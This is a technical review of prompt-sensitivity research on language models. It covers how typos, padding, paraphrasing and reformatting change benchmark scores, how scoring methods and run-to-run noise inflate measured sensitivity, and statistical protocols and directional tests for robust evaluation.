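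Padding hurt three of the open models more than any other family of changes. Quotation marks lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 21.9%, a drop rate of 50%. That is no better than guessing, so the model probably often failed to give an answer in the required form. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since Qwen3 4B lost less than half as much accuracy to padding as Qwen3 8B. Solved examples didn't reliably help. With them, quotation marks lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by 27.3 points instead of 16.5, although Llama 3.3 70B lost less than it did without them.

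Each figure in the table is the largest loss within a family, which makes families with more edits look worse. Suppose that no edit has any real effect and the measured losses vary around zero only by chance. The largest of three losses would then average 0.85 standard deviations, and the largest of six would average 1.27. Averaging all the edits in a family removes this advantage:

| Model | Word-level manipulation | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
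|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.2 | −0.2 (a gain) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 5.2 | −2.6 (a gain) |

The contrast between damaged words and paraphrases holds for Claude Opus 4.5 but nearly disappears for GPT-5. Every edit outside the padding family lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, including adding a persona and putting spaces around punctuation. Similar losses from such different edits suggest a common cause, though Romanou and colleagues don't identify one. The losses also varied greatly between benchmarks. The 95% interval for GPT-5's largest paraphrase loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points, and the interval for word-level manipulation runs from 4.1 to 17.2.

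Two other benchmarks require the model to write its own answer. On the programming test HumanEval, word-level manipulation lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, but mostly because models copied the damaged words into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the drop shows little about whether they understood the task. On GSM8K, padding lowered the same model's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while added context raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.8% to 65.6%.

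### Is paraphrasing harmless?

The small losses from paraphrasing have at least two possible explanations. Models may cope well with rewording, or a paraphrase by GPT-4o may be easier for them to understand than the original, because language models tend to write in a standardised way that is familiar to other models. Romanou and colleagues raise both possibilities, but their data can't distinguish between them.

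*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), by Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, reported much larger losses. They used Llama 3.3 70B to replace words with synonyms throughout each MMLU question, or to change only its sentence structure, for example from active to passive. Synonyms lowered the scores of 23 models by an average of 7.72 points, and new sentence structures lowered them by 1.64. GPT-5-mini's score fell by 9.3 points with synonyms.

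Kostić and colleagues also reworded the answer options, which is probably the main difference from Brittlebench. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities". The option is still correct, but it no longer names the theory, and a person who knows the theory well might hesitate too. Some of the 7.72 points therefore measure how well a model recognises a mangled technical term. On SQuAD, the model answers from a Wikipedia passage, and the rewriting model had to leave the answer text intact. The two kinds of edit had much more similar effects there, with losses of 3.4 and 2.7 points on a measure of word overlap.

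Larger models lost more points on MMLU, which Kostić and colleagues take as evidence that these models are less robust on this test. But GPT-OSS 120B (from 86.1%) and Qwen3 4B (from 66.0%) both lost 9.7 points, so the smaller model lost a larger share of its score.

People who write instructions independently produce more variety than a model that rewords one question. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026), Sadrieh and Štefánik trained models of up to eight billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, each with several human-written templates for the same task. Even after training intended to make the models robust, the gap between the best and worst template was 40% to 57% of performance. This shows that testing a few mild paraphrases can't rule out one that performs badly. The result is consistent with the small average losses in Brittlebench, because it compares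 extremes and some templates also changed the structure of the prompt.

Small models did best when each training batch used only one template. For Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the score on the worst template from 0.21 to 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer. When a batch contained several templates for the same example, they pushed 57% to 64% of the model's parameters in conflicting directions, so the updates partly cancelled out. Two methods that explicitly reward a model for treating equivalent prompts alike are more elaborate but mostly did no better.

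Sentence structure also seems to matter less than spelling when there is no correct answer. *PARSE* (Lacalamita, 2026) asked three models for film recommendations and for ratings of how appropriate it is to share certain information. Grammatical rewrites had minimal effects, but typos and non-standard dialects moved the recommendations towards highly rated, generic films and made the privacy ratings more restrictive.

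### Splitting the variance

An average loss can hide many changed answers, because an edit may also turn wrong answers into right ones. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM library of 68 prompt edits. In one example, swapping easily confused words hardly changed any model's accuracy on ARC, yet it changed about 50 of each model's answers.

Romanou and colleagues therefore look at individual questions. Suppose a model answers four versions of four questions, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

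| Question | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | Share right | Variance within the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

Every version has an accuracy of 50%, so none of the edits seems to do anything. But the model's success on questions B and C depends entirely on the version. If $Y$ is the entry in a cell, $D$ the question and $P$ the version, the total variance splits into two parts:

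$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]$$

The first part measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. It is the variance of the shares 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is 0.125. The second part is the average variance within a row, also 0.125. The total variance is 0.25, so half of it comes from the choice of version. Brittlebench calls this fraction the brittleness score.

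Brittleness accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. Its share was above one half on MMLU and GPQA, while question difficulty accounted for most of the variance on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that many models have now learned the material about equally well and differ mainly in how they handle its surface form. For GPQA, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation. A model that guesses at random on every question gets each one right in some versions and wrong in others, so nearly all of its variance counts as brittleness.

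These shares are upper bounds on the effect of the edits because the researchers ran each version only once. If the four columns above were four runs of the same unedited prompt, the calculation would still give 50%. Separating chance from editing requires repeated runs $R$ and a third term:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_{P,R}[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}_R[Y\mid D,P])\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D,P}\big[\mathrm{Var}_R(Y\mid D,P)\big]$$

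With a single run, the third term is counted as part of the second, and it may not be small. Hu and colleagues found that 7.5% of answers flipped between identical runs of smaller models, which corresponds to a variance of $0.075/2$, or about 0.038. A model with 80% accuracy has a total variance of $0.8\times0.2=0.16$, so at that noise floor chance would account for 23% of the total. That is close to the share reported for the commercial models, whose noise floors in this test are unknown.

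The shares also depend on the chosen edits, since harsher edits would raise them. They miss any change from one wrong answer to another.

### Rankings, pairs of edits and reasoning

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting even one swap between two neighbours as a change. Such a swap lowers the rank correlation with the original ranking from 1 to 0.94. Spaces around punctuation rarely changed the ranking much more than that, since their average correlation was 0.91. Quotation marks and line breaks changed it far more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63. For example, Qwen3 8B beat Qwen3 4B by about three points on the original questions but trailed it by more than six when quotation marks surrounded the prompt.

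An edit that lowers all models' scores by about the same amount barely changes their ranking. The synonyms tested by Kostić and colleagues lowered the MMLU scores of most of the 23 models by seven to ten points, but the correlation between the rankings with and without the synonyms was 0.98.

Real prompts often contain more than one flaw, so Romanou and colleagues also tested pairs of edits on Qwen3 8B with MMLU. Pairs usually did more harm than single edits, and the worst pair lowered the score by about 45 points. The order of the edits also mattered, and Tran gives a simple example of why. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", but merging first gives "Helloworld" because only one word is left to capitalise.

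Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers, helped only slightly. The researchers tested it on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. Without it, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.2%, and with it, from 93.0% to 90.6%. The loss shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points, or by about 15%. (These accuracies are higher than in the main results, probably because this analysis leaves out questions whose answers the scoring program couldn't read and gives large benchmarks more weight.)

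The edits also made the reasoning slightly worse, according to GPT-5's grades, and worse reasoning was correlated with more wrong answers. This fits the idea that reasoning can repair a damaged question only if the damage doesn't spread to the reasoning, but harder questions could also cause both worse reasoning and more wrong answers.

### Changing only the layout

Reformatting leaves every word of the question intact. The standard early study is *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), in which Sclar, Choi and colleagues introduced a tool called FormatSpread. It builds formats from small parts: the capitalisation of labels such as "Question", the separator after them, the space between fields, and the style of the answer options. One format might use "Question:" and "A)", and another "QUESTION-" and "1.". If $m(p_i,\mathcal{D})$ is the accuracy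 on dataset $\mathcal{D}$ with format $p_i$, the spread is

$$\max_i m(p_i,\mathcal{D})-\min_i m(p_i,\mathcal{D})$$

Testing every format on the whole dataset would be expensive, so FormatSpread tests formats on small batches of questions. It spends half of its budget looking for the best format and half looking for the worst. At each step, it draws a plausible accuracy for every format based on the results so far, then tests the most promising one on another batch. It soon stops testing formats that look mediocre. The method needs only the model's answers, and in 2023 it cost less than 10 dollars per task to compare 320 formats on GPT-3.5.

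With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across the models tested, and one task had a spread of 76 points on LLaMA-2-13B. The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other model led by at least two points in another format 14% of the time. A format that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another, so there was no single best format to recommend.

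Among later models, large ones are much steadier than small ones. In *When Punctuation Matters* (2025), Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues compared formats on ten classification and multiple-choice tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | Average spread | Spread after voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
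| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

The two large models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Voting (last column) means asking the same question in several formats and taking the most common answer. It reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases, but every extra format requires another model call. Training small models on varied formats raised their accuracy but made only one of eight significantly less sensitive to format. Sadrieh and Štefánik later found much the same for wording.

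Moving whole parts of a prompt may affect responses more than changing how they are written. Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, tested 11 models on office tasks such as summarising support cases. Their robustness score is the percentage of cases that pass, and a case passes unless the edit changes both the content and the quality of the response. The score averaged 85.5 for general edits such as spelling, punctuation and paraphrase, but 76.3 when they rearranged the instructions and context. They also ran identical prompts twice to measure how much responses vary by chance, and the scores for these repeat runs were uniformly high.

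### Distracting and unrelated text

A distractor adds information that the model should ignore. In the doctor prompt it might be "The doctor's sister sees 5 patients an hour." The answer is still 21, but the model now has a second rate to choose from. "The doctor takes a one-hour break" arguably changes the answer to 14, though it looks just as harmless. Distractors, unlike padding, therefore need a relevance check. Freda Shi's group found in 2023 that unrelated text in school arithmetic problems significantly reduced accuracy, as Kostić and colleagues recount.

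Personas and emotional phrases in Brittlebench are milder because they add no competing facts. Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than one point with either, but the persona caused Llama 3.1 8B's 14.8-point loss.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent collection of rewritten prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions. The five rewriting strategies were paraphrasing, changing the style, and adding ambiguity, typing noise or unrelated text. A single model, Qwen-plus, responded to all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, and Grok 4 Fast graded the responses from 1 to 100.

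Instructions with higher average grades also had grades that varied less between versions, and the relationship accounted for 70% of the variation. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and infer that good prompts are stable. However, much of the relationship may be arithmetic. When most grades are high, a single failure lowers the average and raises the standard deviation, so the two have to be related. For example, if a model scores 95 on all 11 versions of an instruction, the standard deviation is zero. If one version scores 35 instead, the average falls to 89.5 and the standard deviation rises to about 17.

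Some variants also change the request. Adding ambiguity means inserting words such as "roughly" or extra conditions, and a response that suits the vaguer request may deserve a different grade. Yet a text-embedding model placed these variants closest to the originals, at an average distance of 0.07, compared with 0.36 for typing noise. A validity filter based on embeddings would keep the vaguer requests and reject the misspelled ones, even though an invariance test needs variants that preserve the original request.

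The same researchers built a program that rewrites prompts with technical terms and explicit directions, and it reduced the variation in grades for programming tasks by 40.7%. This is useful in practice, but directions such as "format as bullet points" also narrow the user's request.

### Why PromptRobust and Brittlebench disagree

In PromptRobust, replacing words did the most harm and misspellings did less. In Brittlebench, typos and spacing changes were among the most harmful edits, while replacing words with synonyms was nearly harmless for most models. This disagreement is easy to miss because "word-level" refers to synonyms in PromptRobust but mostly to typos and spacing in Brittlebench.

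The most important difference is probably how the changes were chosen. Zhu and colleagues tried many substitutes and kept the damaging ones, some of which changed the task. GPT-4o wrote Brittlebench's paraphrases without knowing how the tested model would respond, and about 98% of human judges' ratings were in the top two of five grades. Searching for damaging changes increases the harm from synonyms much more than the harm from typos, because a synonym can change the meaning and a typo usually can't.

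The two benchmarks also edit different parts of the prompt. PromptRobust edits the instruction, where one wrong word can make a model use the wrong labels for a whole dataset. But a typo there does little, because the instruction is short, familiar and easy to guess. Brittlebench edits the question, which may contain a fact that appears nowhere else. Zheng and colleagues also found that the effect of an edit depends on which part of the prompt it changes.

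Newer models may also handle synonyms better than those of 2023 did, but that can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5-mini lost 9.3 points to the synonyms of Kostić and colleagues. Brittlebench's heavy use of typos must also contribute. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative weight is a matter of judgement. A good test would give one current model the same typos and synonyms in both the instruction and the question, applied once at random and once by search.

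### Choosing an approach

Edits that a simple program can make take almost no time. In the library described by Tran, the median is 24 microseconds per edit. Most of the work is running the model on the results and checking that the edits are valid. In Tran's tests, a language model judged that padding and reformatting always preserved the prompt's meaning, but that word-level edits (including typos) did so only 74% of the time. Preserving the meaning is a stricter standard than keeping the same correct answer.

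For a first test of a new model, typos in the question and quotation marks around it are probably the best value. Both are cheap, seldom change the answer, and have exposed large losses. The other approaches are better suited to more specific questions:

| Approach | What changes | Risk of changing the answer | Cost | Access needed | Failure exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string-level mutation | Letters, spaces and symbols | Low if numbers and negations stay intact | Very low | Answers only | Failure to recover damaged words |
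| Random word-level mutation | Single words | Moderate, and high for technical terms | Low, plus checking | Answers only | Dependence on particular words |
| Search-based attack | The most damaging letters or words | High, because the search favours changes of meaning | Often hundreds of model calls per text | Usually label scores, sometimes answers only | Bad worst cases |
| Gradient-guided edits | The letters or words with the largest estimated effect | High | Fewer model calls, more computation in each | The model's parameters | Bad worst cases |
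| Paraphrase | Whole sentences | Moderate | One call to a rewriting model, plus checking | Answers only | Dependence on phrasing |
| Reformatting | Labels, separators and layout | Very low | One test run per format, less with FormatSpread | Answers only | Scores that hold for one template only |
| Padding | Characters before and after the prompt | Very low | Very low | Answers only | Failure on unusual beginnings and endings |
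| Added context | A persona or emotional phrase | Low for factual questions, higher for open-ended ones | Very low | Answers only | Answers that shift with irrelevant framing |
| Distracting sentences | Irrelevant facts or background | Moderate, because a fact may turn out to be relevant | Writing and checking each one | Answers only | Failure to ignore irrelevant information |

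## How much measured sensitivity comes from scoring and chance

A benchmark score can fall because a model answers worse, but also because it gives the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. It can even change when the prompt stays the same. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring explains much of the prompt sensitivity in the literature. (They are not the Hu and colleagues who built HIVE.)

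### Two ways of scoring

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. The multiple-choice benchmarks are ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA (both school science) and GPQA. The other three, NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), require a written answer. For each benchmark they used 12 prompt templates that kept the question the same and differed mostly in the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format.

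The conventional method on the multiple-choice tests was log-likelihood scoring, in which the model wrote nothing and the program picked the option the model gave the highest probability. On NarrativeQA and MATH, fixed rules compared the model's written answer with the answer key. The alternative on all the tests was a language-model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which read the question, the correct answer and the model's response, then decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

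Both conventional scoring methods can miss correct answers. One template asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as its first token may be a poor guide to its choice. On NarrativeQA, "Fifty years" gets half credit if the reference answer is "50 years", because only one of the two words matches.

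With log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Gemma 2, Google's open model, on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The lower figure is what guessing among four options would give. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28 with this method and 0.005 with the judge. The ranking of the models also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means that both rank the models identically:

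| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

In the MATH row, the rules simplify mathematical expressions and check whether they are equivalent, and they are as stable as the judge. This suggests that stable scoring doesn't require a judge. Newer models don't explain the judge's stability either, since the judge also reduced the standard deviation of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, from 0.14 to 0.02.

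### How far the argument reaches

The last column of the table looks better than the middle one partly because it ranks seven models instead of four. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8 with four models, but only to 0.96 with seven. The commercial models are also stronger, so they usually stay at the top. A fair comparison uses the same models in both columns, and in that comparison the rankings on GPQA still changed a lot from template to template.

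On the multiple-choice tests, the experiment changed both how the model answered and how its answers were scored. Log-likelihood scoring uses the model's probabilities, while the judge grades text the model has written, so part of the improvement may come from letting the model write its answer.

As in Brittlebench, individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Hua and colleagues had three students mark one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was right under every template or wrong under every one. The figure was 86% for ARC-Challenge but only 52% for GPQA. On about a quarter of the questions, and nearly half of those from GPQA, the model was therefore right under some templates and wrong under others, though Hua and colleagues regard the agreement as high.

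Some of those changes may be chance, because the students marked no repeated runs of the same template. Suppose the models were as noisy as those in HIVE, where 7.5% of answers flip between two identical runs. If the noise affected every question equally, 12 identical runs would all agree on about 62% of questions. If it came entirely from a few questions that the model answers at random, they would agree on 85%. The observed 73% lies between the two, so it doesn't show whether the templates affected individual answers.

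For prompt mutation, the largest gap in the scoring argument is that the templates contained no typos. A misspelled fact can make a model solve the wrong problem, and no scoring method can make that answer correct. Hu and colleagues read 20 dictation failures, and none was due to the format of the answer. The scoring argument is stronger for edits that disturb the form of the reply. In Brittlebench, for example, putting quotation marks around the prompt halved Llama 3.1 8B's score.

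Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested the argument on actual mutations, though with models that are now old. They made four mutated versions of each MMLU question and compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the option that the model chose in writing. To measure consistency, they used entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i P_i\log_2 P_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of the four versions that led to answer $i$. The entropy is 0 if all four answers agree, 0.81 if one differs from the other three, and 2 if all four differ.

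| Model | Typos, first token | Typos, written answer | Word swaps, first token | Word swaps, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

For the first three models, scoring the written answer instead of the first token removed a third or more of the apparent sensitivity to typos. For Mistral it removed none, probably because Mistral's first token already matched its written answer 90% of the time, compared with 43% for Gemma. A good deal of variation remained, since an entropy of 0.40 is what you would get if about half the questions had one answer out of four that differed from the rest. Some of this variation may come from shuffling the options, which the researchers did to cancel out the models' preference for particular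 letters.

### Judges react to wording too

A judge solves the problem of rigid matching but is itself a language model with a prompt. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how much the wording of that prompt matters by giving 25 judges 880 items from four tasks: checking a fact, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses. Each item came with two instructions meant to ask for the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

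Each judge saw both versions twice. The researchers calculated how often it gave the same verdict under different wordings and subtracted how often it agreed with itself when nothing changed:

$$\Delta=\text{agreement across wordings}-\text{agreement on repeats}$$

The average difference between rewording the instruction and repeating it was −0.181 for coherence, −0.057 for facts, −0.045 for preference and −0.034 for relevance. This means rewording changed about 18 more coherence ratings in every 100 than repeating did. Much of the coherence difference comes from the five-point scale, which gives each rating more values it can change to. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high or low, the difference shrank to −0.074.

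They also warn that a noisy judge can look stable on this measure because it has little agreement to lose. One DeepSeek judge agreed with itself on 63.0% of coherence ratings when the prompt was repeated and 62.8% when it was reworded. A small Llama 3 judge gave the same ratings every time the prompt was repeated but kept only 66.8% of them after rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

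These results probably overstate the problem for Hua and colleagues, whose judge was given the correct answer and only had to compare responses with it. On ARC-Challenge, replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge changed no model's average by more than one percentage point. But the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy across templates, one measure of sensitivity, fell from 0.020 when it judged its own answers to 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. The judge also agreed with people less on NarrativeQA than on the other benchmarks, although people agreed with each other less there too.

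A judge in a mutation test should have a fixed prompt and receive the original question instead of the mutated one. Otherwise a typo may affect the judge as well as the model under test.

### Why identical runs disagree

Better scoring doesn't remove random variation in results. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how much reasoning results vary, finds that repairing prompts and answer parsers corrects systematic errors but leaves the variation between repeated runs.

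Hu and colleagues trace HIVE's noise floor to how the hardware does the calculations, not to random sampling. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6. A graphics chip may add the same numbers in a different order on each run. Processing several questions in one batch, with filler tokens in front of the shorter ones, can also change the calculation. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference decides which one the model writes, and the rest of the output can differ too.

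The noise floor depends on the whole setup, not just the model. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, ran six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on four benchmarks. With every setting fixed, repeated runs produced exactly the same text, so the noise floor was zero. Changing only the batch size from 32 to 8 flipped 4.2% of the answers between right and wrong.

They mainly studied the date, which many models' chat templates insert before the user's message. Switching between two plausible dates from 2024 to 2026 flipped the outcome on a median of 6.6% of the questions, even though the answers didn't depend on the date. Average accuracy moved by only about 2 points because most of the flips cancelled out. Moving the date by a single day flipped 4.3%. If a tester runs the clean prompts on Monday and the misspelled ones on Tuesday, the date change alone may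 therefore flip the outcome on several percent of the questions.

A noise floor of zero can also mislead. In a fully reproducible setup, the mutation causes every flip, but an edit that should matter even less, such as a different date, might have caused nearly as many. To conclude that a model is sensitive to typos in particular, the tester needs to show that typos cause more flips than this kind of placebo edit.

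Commercial services give testers less control over the setup. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini was run at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. The average share of distinct outputs was still 0.24 for exact repeats, compared with 0.57 for altered prompts. Any difference in the text counted as a distinct output, so these figures overstate how often the answer itself changed. Chance also affects results on longer tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated benchmark runs ten times with models working as software agents, and found that a gain of 3 percentage points in a single run could be due to chance alone, even at temperature 0.

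### A worked example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 775 after an operator has added typos. A question is "broken" if the model gets it right the first time and wrong the second, and "fixed" if the reverse happens. These invented results include a repeat of each run:

| Comparison | Broken | Fixed | Net change | Total flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
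| Clean, then clean again | 38 | 37 | −1 | 75 |
| Clean, then mutated | 70 | 45 | −25 | 115 |
| Mutated, then mutated again | 42 | 41 | −1 | 83 |

Counting only the answers that go from right to wrong would be misleading. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which changed names and number formats in arithmetic problems, defines each such change as a flip. By that definition, the model above has 70 flips with edited prompts, but it also has 38 when the prompts are left unchanged.

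The net change and the number of flips need separate tests. For the net change, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which ignores the questions whose outcome stayed the same. If the typos had no overall effect, broken and fixed questions would be equally common, apart from chance. With $b$ broken and $c$ fixed, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{70-45}{\sqrt{115}}\approx 2.33$$

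A difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The 95% interval for the paired loss runs from about 0.4 to 4.6 percentage points. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated 800 and 775 as scores on two unrelated sets of questions, the probability would rise to about 17%, and the loss would look like noise.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test on samples of up to 100 pairs. They advise against the common "exact conditional" version, which is too conservative and misses real effects. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. In the example, this lowers the p-value from 0.025 to 0.020. The mid-p version did not exceed the intended 5% false alarm rate in any of their 9,595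 scenarios.

Reruns don't need to be subtracted from the net change, because noise breaks and fixes questions about equally often. They do need to be subtracted from the flips. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly in its clean form, and $q$ the probability for its mutated form. A clean and a mutated run disagree with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Two clean runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two mutated runs with probability $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates leaves

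$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

In the example, the reruns average 79 flips, so the excess is $115-79=36$, or 3.6% of the questions. The typos could have completely reversed the outcome of 36 questions, or changed the chance of success by 50 percentage points on 144.

The excess depends on the square of the change in each question's chance of success, so small changes spread over many questions barely affect it. If typos lowered the chance of success from 90% to 70% on every question, accuracy would fall by 20 points, but the excess would be only 4%. This is also why JudgeSense's noisy judges can look stable. Both the accuracy change and the excess are needed, because a mutation that breaks 60 questions and fixes 60 others leaves accuracy unchanged but may produce a large excess.

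McNemar's test can also check whether chance could explain the excess. Suppose 78 questions flipped after mutation but not in the clean rerun, and 38 flipped in the rerun but not after mutation. Then $z=40/\sqrt{116}\approx3.7$. A difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance in about 2 of 10,000 tests.

### How many questions and runs

If a share $f$ of the answers flips among $n$ questions, the net change has to exceed roughly

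$$1.96\sqrt{f/n}$$

to pass the test at the 5% level. With 10% of answers flipping, that is 4.4 percentage points for 200 questions and 2 points for 1,000. Detecting a one-point loss takes nearly 4,000 questions, and even then a true loss of exactly one point would pass only about half the time. Many of the typo effects in this literature are no larger than that.

Averaging several runs reduces the noise in a model's answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this noise from noise in the choice of questions. For two typical models on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect is about 11 points. Pairing the questions lowers this to 8, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Rerunning the same questions can't show whether the result would hold for others, so the final interval should also reflect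 the choice of questions.

Testing many operators also raises the chance of a false positive. If 20 harmless operators are each tested at the 5% level, one is expected to appear significant by chance. Holm's correction accounts for this by sorting the p-values and comparing the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. If the typo operator in the example were one of five, its p-value of 0.020 would miss the first threshold of 0.01. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, applies this correction to 36 comparisons per benchmark and reports the broken and fixed questions for each.

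### A minimum protocol

A mutation test that separates typos from scoring and chance needs at least the following:

1. Fix the model version, date, batch size and decoding settings, and save the complete prompt. Of 11 common evaluation systems that Zahran and colleagues examined, none fixed the date by default.
2. Run the clean prompts at least twice and at least one mutated set twice, mixing clean and mutated prompts in time so that a change in the service affects both. If the clean reruns are identical, add a placebo edit.
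3. Use the same questions in every condition and compare each one with its own clean version.
4. Generate the mutations with several random seeds, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky set of typos. Calculate intervals by resampling whole questions, not single answers.
5. Score answers by whether they are equivalent to the correct one. A good parser is enough for numbers, and unit tests for code, while free text usually needs a judge that has the correct answer. Count refusals and unreadable answers separately, and read a sample of the flips. Qwen3 8B scored near zero on HumanEval in an early HIVE run because its reasoning used up the whole token limit before it could answer.
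6. Report the clean accuracy, the net change with its interval, the numbers of broken and fixed questions, and the flips between identical runs. Correct for the number of operators and models.

For 1,000 questions and five seeds, this takes eight runs: two clean, five mutated and one repeat of a mutated set. The total of 8,000 model calls is far fewer than PromptRobust uses to search for a single adversarial instruction. A tester who can't run that many would do better to drop some operators than the clean rerun, which is needed to tell how many of the flips came from the edit.

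## Edits that should change the answer

Suppose a program has memorised 21 as the answer to the doctor problem and gives it whenever a prompt mentions a busy doctor. It passes every invariance test on that prompt with a performance drop rate of zero, however bad the typos. But it still answers 21 when the doctor sees 9 patients an hour and the correct answer is 27. A directional test, in which the edit changes the correct answer, exposes this failure.

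Some recent benchmarks still don't include edits that should change the answer. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) varies the politeness, spacing and structure of its prompts, but every variation preserves the meaning, so a program with memorised answers would look perfectly stable.

### Earlier work on ignored edits

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that an image classifier can be too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too invariant to relevant ones at the same time. For almost any image, they could alter the content that defines its class without changing the network's hidden activations.

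CheckList allows a direct comparison for text. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two classifiers that decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing:

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | BERT failures | RoBERTa failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two adjacent letters | No | 18.2% | 12.0% |
| Change a name in both questions | No | 11.8% | 9.4% |
| Change a name in only one question | Yes, to "different" | 35.1% | 30.1% |

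The classifiers failed about three times as often when the new name should have changed their verdict as when it shouldn't have.

Some directional tests miss models that ignore edits. CheckList's test, for example, adds "You are lame." to the input and requires only that the predicted sentiment not become more positive, so a classifier that ignores the addition passes. A stricter test specifies the new answer.

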